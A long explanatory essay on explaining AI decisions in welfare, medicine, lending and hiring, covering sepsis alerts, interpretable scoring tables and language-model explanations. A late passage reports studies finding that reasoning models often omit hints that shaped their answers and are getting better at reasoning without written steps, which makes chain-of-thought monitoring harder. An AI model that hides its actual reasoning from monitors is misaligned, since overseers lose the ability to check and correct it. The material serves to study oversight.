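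Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that a council of welfare recipients, whom the city had consulted, sharply criticised the project as a whole. Explaining how the model scores people doesn't address whether the city should be scoring them.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of American patients, sells hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis.

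Aquino (2019) describes how one hospital in St Louis used the first version. The software scanned each patient's record every 15 minutes and displayed an alert if the risk reached 6 per cent in the emergency department or 8 per cent on a ward. Clinicians could start treatment, or they could reply that the symptoms didn't fit or that the patient was already receiving treatment. They responded to about 50 to 60 per cent of alerts within half an hour.

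The hospital knew the kinds of input the model used, including vital signs, other illnesses, blood tests and drugs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was a form of logistic regression. Anyone with its weights could therefore have calculated each input's exact contribution to the log-odds. If that calculation had shown that antibiotics raised a patient's predicted risk, the result would have been faithful to the model and medically plausible, since people on antibiotics often have infections.

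But doctors prescribe antibiotics after they suspect an infection. A model that relies on the prescription may be telling them what they already think. Researchers tested this using the records of 77,000 adults, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). They measured how often a patient with sepsis received a higher score than a patient without it, so guessing would give 50 per cent:

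| Scores included | Result |
|---|---|
| Entire hospital stay | 87% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The model had almost no predictive value in the period when a warning would have been most useful. The researchers needed the time of every score, diagnosis and test order to discover this. An attribution for a single score doesn't include that history.

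The model's prediction target was also in dispute. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* accepted Epic's analysis but considered its definition of sepsis, based only on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model that predicts billing codes well can still be poor at identifying which patients are ill.

The evidence on the model's usefulness is mixed. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and it outperformed the first version in all four. On the measure in the table above, it scored 82 to 92 per cent before patients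 met the criteria for sepsis, and 80 to 90 per cent before doctors showed signs of suspecting it.

The new version's usefulness still depended on the hospital. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system would have needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and another a threshold of 37. Between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients flagged at such thresholds did not have sepsis. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count. As a result, 30 per cent of patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan had no reliable score before they met the criteria. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

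### Who holds the evidence?

A hospital that buys a sepsis model has the patients' records, but the supplier may have the training data and the weights, so neither can investigate every step alone. The hospital can test whether alerts come too late, as the Michigan researchers did, but it needs the supplier's help to find out how the model learned to rely on antibiotics.

The same division exists in lending and hiring. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, points out that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. A decision may pass through a cloud provider, a model developer, a software company and the business that uses the result. The business often logs what it sent to an AI service and what came back, but not the model's version, settings or thresholds. If the supplier has since updated the model, nobody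 may be able to reproduce the decision. A post-hoc explanation would then describe the current model, which may never have scored the person complaining.

Confidentiality can make outside investigation harder. Amnesty International asked NNIT, a supplier to Denmark's welfare system, about its contracts with the authorities. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the company declined to give further information, citing confidentiality obligations. Amsterdam disclosed its material immediately, but Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code in an earlier investigation of another city's welfare scoring.

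### Should doctors rely on validation instead?

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations of individual predictions falsely reassure doctors, and that rigorous validation is a more direct way to make medical AI safe. They accept that explanations can help describe a model's general behaviour. But a doctor who sees an explanation for one patient usually can't tell whether it makes sense, and has to rely on intuition.

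A heatmap of a medical image, for example, may highlight an area in which a radiologist recognises a kidney, but the model may have responded to some other pattern in the same pixels. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because doctors may wrongly believe that they understand the model better.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises a talk Ghassemi gave before the article appeared. She said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population, and she recommended using explanations to audit and monitor models.

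Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the argument about individual patients applies mainly to images, because a single pixel, unlike an entry in a medical record, means nothing by itself. If an explanation names a patient's glucose level and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction. Doctors who notice strange reasons can report them, which may expose a fault that affects many patients.

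Cinà and colleagues also argue that a hospital can demand both explanation and validation rather than choosing between them. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. An explanation could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins. Some critics point out that doctors already use drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Cinà and colleagues answer that medicine demands more understanding of complex tools, such as radiography machines, which only specialists may operate.

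The sepsis model partly supports both sides. Its inputs had clear meanings, so a developer who saw that antibiotics raised the score might well have asked when doctors prescribed them. But a doctor reading the same explanation at the bedside could easily have found it reassuring. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, warns that clinicians may mistake the correlations in an explanation for causes. Only a test against the time of each order could show how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from doctors' suspicions. Smart Check is stronger evidence for validation, because even a model that the city could inspect directly failed in ways that appeared only in use.

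A model that passes validation can still be wrong about an individual patient, and the test is only as reliable as its labels. Testing against billing codes, for example, would have repeated the mistake in Epic's target.

### What regulators ask for besides explanations

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, treats explanations as one part of a larger record. Its guidance, *Task 3*, tells organisations that tools for explaining a "black box" model won't give them a full picture, and that they should make this clear to their staff and the people affected. The guidance says they should also document which data they used for training and testing, what they did about bias, and how each update changed the model's outputs. An organisation that buys a model may need to ask the supplier for this information.

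The Earnest settlement is more specific, although it binds only one company. For each application, Earnest must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, and the final decision. For loans it grants, it must also record the price and any later missed payments. At least once a year, it must inventory its models, listing their training data, parameters, dates of use, and discrimination test results. A separate inventory covers the knockout rules. With these records, an investigator could identify the model that scored an applicant on a given day, rerun it, and see whether the refusal came from a rule, the score, or an employee.

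Earnest must also have a way to check every reason on every refusal notice and to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions. It must repeat its discrimination tests every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee.

The European Union's AI Act will also require logs and monitoring for high-risk systems once its postponed rules apply. The US government is withdrawing a similar requirement in healthcare. Since January 2025, suppliers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 kinds of information about any predictive tool in the software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended patients, training data, known risks, validation and performance.

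Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that a new rule ends this requirement. In the final text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC presents the changes as a way to reduce burdens on software developers and healthcare providers. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026, and some provisions on 1 January 2027. Hospitals that still want the information will have to negotiate for it in their contracts or run their own tests.

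## Would models that are interpretable by design solve the problem?

A bank or hospital can avoid post-hoc explanations by choosing a model that people can read. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should, because an explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong and such a model is often no more accurate than a readable one.

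### Rudin's argument

An explanation that described the model correctly for every possible case would be the same function as the model, so the bank could discard the model and use the explanation. If the bank still needs the complicated model, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. Rudin imagines an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time. A reader who can't tell whether their case is in the other 10 per cent has little reason to trust the explanation.

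An explanation can also match a model's outputs but rely on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. It found that race affected the scores even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model could have used race to approximate a curve it couldn't represent.

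Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs over 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with 5 per cent if each form had only five entries.

Rudin's claim about accuracy covers only data whose inputs mean something by themselves, such as age or number of late payments. She reports that on such data, simple models are about as accurate as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. She suggests that model multiplicity explains this, because if many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple. Readability can also improve accuracy by helping developers find mistakes in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance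 by at most 1 per cent, and her team gained more by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data.

### Scoring tables and additive models

A scoring table gives points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. Rudin reproduces one for predicting whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| At least five prior arrests | 1 |
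| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone released at 22 with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, gets 2 points and a risk of 73.1 per cent. Someone released at 45 with the same record gets 0 points and a risk of 26.9 per cent.

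The table looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the facts and the points from data. It considers whole-number weights from −10 to 10 and minimises

average prediction error + λ × number of facts used

where a larger λ produces a shorter table. This search is much harder than fitting an ordinary logistic regression. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression would be quicker, but Rudin says the result tends to be inaccurate.

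A generalised additive model uses a curve for each input instead of points. Caruana, Lou and colleagues built one in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die. The model adds the values of these curves to a constant to get the log-odds of death. Doctors can look at every curve, and at a coloured grid for each pair of inputs that the model includes. Amsterdam's Smart Check uses a model of this type, called an explainable boosting machine.

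In the pneumonia model, β₀ is roughly −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, the total is −0.85, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or 30 per cent. For a 40-year-old with the same temperature, the age term is about −0.25 instead of 0.35, which lowers the risk to 19 per cent.

### Asthma and pneumonia

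The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s to help hospitals decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. The researchers trained several kinds of model, one of which learned simple rules. One of those rules, which Lipton later cited, was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma directly to intensive care, which lowered their risk, so sending them home because of the prediction would have been dangerous. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

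The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, and they had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients instead.

When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these data two decades later, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected the same cause, since these patients may also receive earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can correct an additive model by setting a term to zero or redrawing its curve. However, the expert can't learn from the records how high the risk from asthma should be, because the records mostly describe patients who received intensive treatment.

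A post-hoc method could also have found the asthma pattern, for instance by switching asthma on and off in each record and comparing the outputs. But someone would have had to think of testing asthma, or test every input. In the additive model, every term was visible, including the ones nobody had suspected.

### How much accuracy does an interpretable model cost?

On the pneumonia data, using an interpretable model did not reduce accuracy. Caruana and colleagues measured how often a patient who died had received a higher risk score than one who survived. The additive model with pairs of inputs reached 85.7 per cent, compared with 84.9 for boosted trees, 84.6 for a random forest and 84.3 for logistic regression.

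Larger comparisons are less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 tabular datasets and kept 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report results for 99 entries on this benchmark as of late October 2026, including these:

| Model | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
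| LightGBM, boosted decision trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, reflect how often one model beats another. LightGBM's lead of 157 points means it should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 71 per cent of datasets. But as *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out, Elo doesn't preserve the size of the differences. The last column shows this better, because it gives the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the model's. As a rough guide, for every 100 errors the explainable boosting machine makes, LightGBM makes 96 and Kumo-Tabular 83.

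Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees, one of the types of model she had in mind. The gap is larger with a newer type, networks like Kumo-Tabular, which developers train on many other tables, often artificial ones. The trained network then predicts outcomes in a new table from that table's labelled examples, without further training. The benchmark may also slightly overstate the performance of the explainable boosting machine, because each of its entries combines several trained versions, and a single readable model would probably do a little worse.

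The gap varies a lot between datasets. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.843, and the best alternative, a pretrained network, scored 0.844. The network needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six models on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. The explainable boosting machine had the best average rank, just ahead of LightGBM, and the study's own more compact models trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points out of 100.

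The simplest interpretable models can perform much worse than complex ones. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression came close to XGBoost on one dataset, scoring 0.701 against 0.716 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but on another it scored 0.476 against 0.942. Additive models can fit a curve to each input, which helps when an input's effect isn't a straight line, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs.

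A bank also cannot easily know in advance which interpretable model will suit its data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared such models on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a formula did best at predicting quantities. The researchers found no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, so a lender would have to try several types.

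The case for interpretable models is weaker for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin acknowledged that deep learning had major advantages there. She pointed to networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, such as a bird's head with the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. By her account, these were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from. But a neural network still calculates the similarities, so the user learns that two patches match but not in what respect. For text, Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree", and proposes that language models pass what they extract to a readable probabilistic model, which would do the reasoning.

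Rudin proposed two policies. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Judging by TabArena's results, many lenders could now get around such a ban by showing that a pretrained network performs better. The weaker one would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A regulator could then ask whether a difference of 0.001, as in the cardiovascular study, justifies using a model that nobody can interpret.

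### Problems that remain in a readable model

An additive model can become too large for anyone to follow. Caruana and colleagues built one with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. They say that fewer than a hundred terms usually matter for any one patient, but a doctor who reads only six is still relying on a summary, although each number in it is exact. Decision trees have the same problem. Billa and colleagues limited theirs to six levels because deeper ones can have hundreds or thousands of branching points.

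Rudin answers that even when a model is long, the reason for a single decision can be short. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as "short credit history and at least one bad past loan" or "at least four bad past loans". The list might contain hundreds of conditions, but any one that the applicant meets is a complete and correct reason for the refusal. However, an applicant who meets two conditions and is told about only one could fix that problem and still be refused.

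The inputs can be harder to understand than the model. In the pneumonia model, the curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded value in that range. The data contained a zero for 91 per cent of patients, apparently because their heart rate was normal or nobody had measured it. A missing kidney test also lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't usually order the test for people who look healthy. It would be a mistake to read these curves as facts about the body, but the researchers noticed the strange coding only because they could see the heart rate curve.

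People can also understand a model and still find it unfair. Rudin presents a short list of rules that is about as accurate as COMPAS for defendants in one Florida county. Its first rule predicts an arrest within two years for any man aged 18 to 20. A 19-year-old man with no prior offences therefore gets a prediction of arrest, while a woman of the same age and record does not. This example supports Rudin's argument that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model, but someone still has to decide whether to remove the rule.

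Model multiplicity affects interpretable models too. Rudin considers this an advantage, because experts can pick the version that makes the most sense to them. But a bank could also pick the version whose reasons are easiest to defend. Applicants would then receive an accurate explanation of a model that the bank chose partly for how its explanations sound.

### Can a partial explanation be good enough?

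Rudin's argument shows that a simpler explanation can't match a complicated model everywhere, but it doesn't follow that every statement about such a model is wrong. The statement "With debt payments at 38 per cent of income, this application would have succeeded" leaves out nearly everything about the model but may be exactly true.

Explanations that are sometimes false can also be useful to people who can catch the errors, as DeGrave and colleagues could by altering the X-rays. Rudin's warning applies much more strongly to a refused applicant, who usually can't catch them. Rudin accepts some limited uses, granting that a saliency map can show which parts of an image a network ignores. She would call many of these methods "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Her argument is strongest when someone offers a summary as the grounds for a particular decision.

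### Which questions does a readable model answer?

An interpretable model that is small enough to follow is a better guide to its own behaviour than any post-hoc method. Anyone can recalculate the 73.1 per cent in the scoring table, and the result does not depend on a baseline or on sampling.

Interpretable design doesn't explain how a model came to behave as it does. In the asthma case, finding that out required knowing how hospitals treated the patients.

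Whether a decision is right also depends on facts outside the model, though a readable model makes it obvious that some of them are missing. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Many judges may not know this, but they would see it at once in a scoring table. But seeing the formula doesn't guarantee better judgment. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the formula sometimes corrected the model's mistakes less.

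Someone who wants a different decision from a bank can use a readable model to find exactly what change would be enough, as long as the bank keeps the same model. But that change may not be possible. A former prisoner could understand every line of the scoring table and still have no way to lower the score, because nobody can undo an arrest or change their age at release.

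## Can a language model be explained by its own account or its internals?

Scoring tables and additive models need inputs with fixed meanings, such as age or the number of late payments. Covering letters and doctors' notes aren't organised into such inputs, but an employer or hospital can give the text to a language model and ask it to recommend a decision. A language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of writing to predict missing or following words.

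### Attributing an output to words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models write an answer by scoring every token in their vocabulary, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Attribution methods estimate how much each input token contributed to one of those scores. That may be enough if the whole answer is "invite" or "reject". But a 200-token assessment of a 500-token job application involves the scores of 200 chosen tokens, and so 100,000 attributions to the application alone. Each new token also becomes an input for the next, so the end of the assessment may be attributed largely to its beginning. Adding up the attributions doesn't help much, since many of them concern phrasing, such as why the model wrote "owing to" instead of "because of".

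Leaving out a word is also harder than leaving out a number. Without "not", the sentence "she has not missed a payment" means the opposite. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that the usual replacements for an omitted word, such as random tokens or zeros, produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. The deletion test for images has the same problem.

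Some methods also favour certain positions or words regardless of the text's content. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two small language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to classify meaningless sequences of 20 tokens. In one dataset, each sequence was a random mixture of full stops and commas. The labels were also random, so the models had nothing to learn and did no better than chance. Without any bias, each of the 20 positions should have received the highest attribution about equally often.

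The researchers measured the distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For the full stops and commas, plain gradients scored 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.11 and 0.16, but on ModernBERT it tended to favour full stops over commas. A model can itself be biased, but every method should then reveal that bias, so the differences between methods show that some of the measured bias came from the methods. Two standard faithfulness tests gave every method a score close to zero, so they did not single out plain gradients.

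The bias was weaker when the texts contained something for the models to detect. Kamp and colleagues trained the models to recognise statements about cause and effect, which they did almost perfectly, and tested them on groups of three sentences in all six possible orders. BERT's attributions were slightly higher for the last sentence, while ModernBERT's were generally more even. These texts averaged 64 words and the output was a single label, so the experiment doesn't show how the attribution methods behave on long answers.

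For a classifier of short texts, an attribution can suggest which phrase to change before running the model again, but it shouldn't be the stated reason for rejecting someone. With longer answers, an employer can skip the attribution and test a suspicion directly, running each version of an application many times because language models often choose tokens partly at random. Suppose the model recommends an interview in 40 of 50 runs on one application, but in only 25 of 50 after someone adds a sentence about parental leave. That difference is fairly strong evidence that the sentence affects the recommendation, but this method only detects effects that someone thinks to test for.

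### The model's own reasons

One can also ask the model why it recommended rejection. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Madsen and colleagues stress that standard training does nothing to make this text reflect how the model reaches its answer. The text may therefore be a plausible argument for the answer rather than a record of how the model reached it.

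Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, select the cases in which the hint makes the model switch to that answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. An employer could run a similar test by changing only the applicant's age. If the recommendation changes but the stated reasons still mention only experience, they omit a factor that affected the recommendation.

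In another test, which Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, researchers cut the model's written reasoning short or insert a mistake, then let the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that part of the text. The text might still describe the right considerations, so this result alone doesn't prove it false.

OpenAI has studied a less demanding property, monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify specific aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces tests of whether reading a model's reasoning helps an observer do this. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's abilities and be easier to monitor, but it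 needed more computing power. A model's reasoning can pass these tests and still omit a minor factor that decided a close case against an applicant.

Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. For *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any steps. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than its predecessors at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words.

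OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models reason better without written steps if their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Developers want better prediction anyway, because it makes models more capable in general, so the trend toward better reasoning without written steps is unlikely to reverse by itself.

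When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without written steps, at least some of those steps must contribute to the answer. Sorting a job application probably takes less calculation than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a current model may reach its recommendation without relying on any steps it writes down.

A model's written reasons can still be useful as claims to check. If they mention a two-year gap in employment, a recruiter can look for it in the CV, although the experiments on written rationales suggest that readers often just follow the advice. But the reasons can't establish that the model ignored the applicant's age or sex. To test for that, an employer has to vary those details and compare the recommendations.

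### One model explaining another

A bank might keep its ordinary credit model and use a language model only to explain the scores. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 39,239 LendingClub loans, each described by 24 inputs. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by importance, using SHAP for XGBoost and, for the logistic regression, each coefficient multiplied by the input's value.

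When the researchers gave three language models the ranking and asked them to return it, the models made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, changing "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in the name of an input about late payments. But the models only had to return bare lists, so the test couldn't show whether a language model would add false claims when turning the list into a letter, for example that paying off one debt would secure the loan.

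In a harder test, the language models received an applicant's data, the predicted chance of default and the actual outcome, but no ranking. They had to name the four most important inputs. Some prompts also included two other applicants with their correct rankings. The table shows the average percentage of the top four that the language models found, next to what random guessing would achieve:

| | Logistic regression | With two examples | XGBoost | With two examples |
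|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9 | 51.5 | 21.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4 | 41.5 | 23.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7 | 18.2 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| Random guess | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Without examples, three of the six results were worse than guessing. Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on general ideas about what makes borrowers risky, which may not match what a particular credit model learned. The answer key may partly explain the poor results for the logistic regression. Multiplying a coefficient by an input's value measures the input's effect relative to a value of zero, so an input that is large for every applicant can rank high for all of them. This could also explain why two examples helped more with the logistic regression, since a language model could reuse much of the ranking it had just seen.

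A single applicant's data and score are compatible with countless credit models, so a language model that can't query the real one has to guess which it is. This is the main obstacle, and newer language models' greater knowledge of lending wouldn't remove it. A bank could reasonably use a language model today to put a list of reasons into plain English, provided somebody checks the letter against the list. The letter would then be as reliable as the attribution behind the list. The bank should not send a refused applicant a list that the language model made up from the application.

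### Neurons and learned features

Researchers with access to a language model's parameters can examine its internal computation. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called its internal state, which it updates over many layers. Neurons do much of this updating. Each neuron calculates a single number from the state, called its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the state. The final state determines the token scores, so researchers can estimate which tokens' scores a neuron raises. If a neuron directly raises the score of "reject" by 0.5 per unit of activation, an activation of 3 adds 1.5. The total effect can differ because the change may also affect what later layers compute.

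For years, many researchers thought single neurons were the wrong thing to study, because a neuron often responds to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

Researchers therefore began to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the internal state as a sum of learned features:

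state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that feature for the current token. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero, so only a few features describe each token. People then name a feature after the texts in which it is strongest. Features found this way include ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and behaviour relevant to safety. But Madsen and colleagues, who advocate a different approach, cite evidence that the features change with the random seed. In the same research, random versions of the autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some standard tests.

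A feature's name is a hypothesis about what the feature does, and researchers can test it by changing the feature, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on X-rays. Suppose a feature is strong whenever an application mentions pregnancy. If switching it off changes "reject" to "invite", the feature probably affected the recommendation. If nothing changes, other parts of the model may be carrying the same information. Detecting information in the model's internal state is weaker evidence, because a separate classifier might be able to read an applicant's sex from that state even if the model never uses the information.

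In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about another 7 per cent have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for much of the difference.

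On this view, most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and expanded to related ones. A neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the percentage depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one concept. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages.

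Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Its contribution is easy to describe even though the subjects are unrelated. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

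Explaining a model by its neurons also depends on how many neurons one would have to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few matter at a time. In the model tested, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 candidate neurons per layer for each token made predictions only 2.9 per cent worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, applied the same limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Both may be right, since a model can have readable neurons and still use too many for anyone to follow.

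These methods are already useful for investigating models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons also controlled behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, but has shifted towards nearer-term safety work, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

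An auditor with access to a model's internals could use them to find a suspicious dependence on pregnancy or ethnicity, then confirm it by altering applications. But the internals can't yet reveal all the reasons a particular applicant was rejected. Many employers can't examine the internals at all, because they use a commercial model over the internet and never see its parameters.

### Language models trained to be interpretable

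Madsen and colleagues, at Guide Labs, propose building the explanation into the language model during training. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, it converts its internal state into contributions from named concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts don't cover. The score of an output token y is then

score(y) = sum of the concepts' contributions to y + remainder

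This equation is exact. Suppose the score for "reject" is 3.2, with 1.8 from "gaps in employment", 0.6 from "informal tone" and a remainder of 0.8. Removing the first concept lowers the score to 1.4. If "invite" scores 2.9, none of it from "gaps in employment", the model then favours "invite".

The model was also trained to fill in hidden words, so its training included a marker for a missing word. Hiding a word is therefore a reasonable way to measure its influence, though hiding one word at a time can miss the influence of two words that each have the same effect. Finally, the model can retrieve training texts whose representations are similar to that of its output. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those texts caused the output.

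The equation guarantees less about what the concepts mean. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to the score would be numerically correct, but its label would not mention gender. A large remainder would leave much of the score unexplained. An ordinary neural network still calculates the concepts from the text, so a person can see that "gaps in employment" counted against an applicant but not how the model decided there were gaps.

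The labels came from other models. Guide Labs used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to apply them to over a trillion tokens. It set a low bar for labels that might appear in a rejection letter. A label passed its checks if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance, meaning that the concept was at least minimally present.

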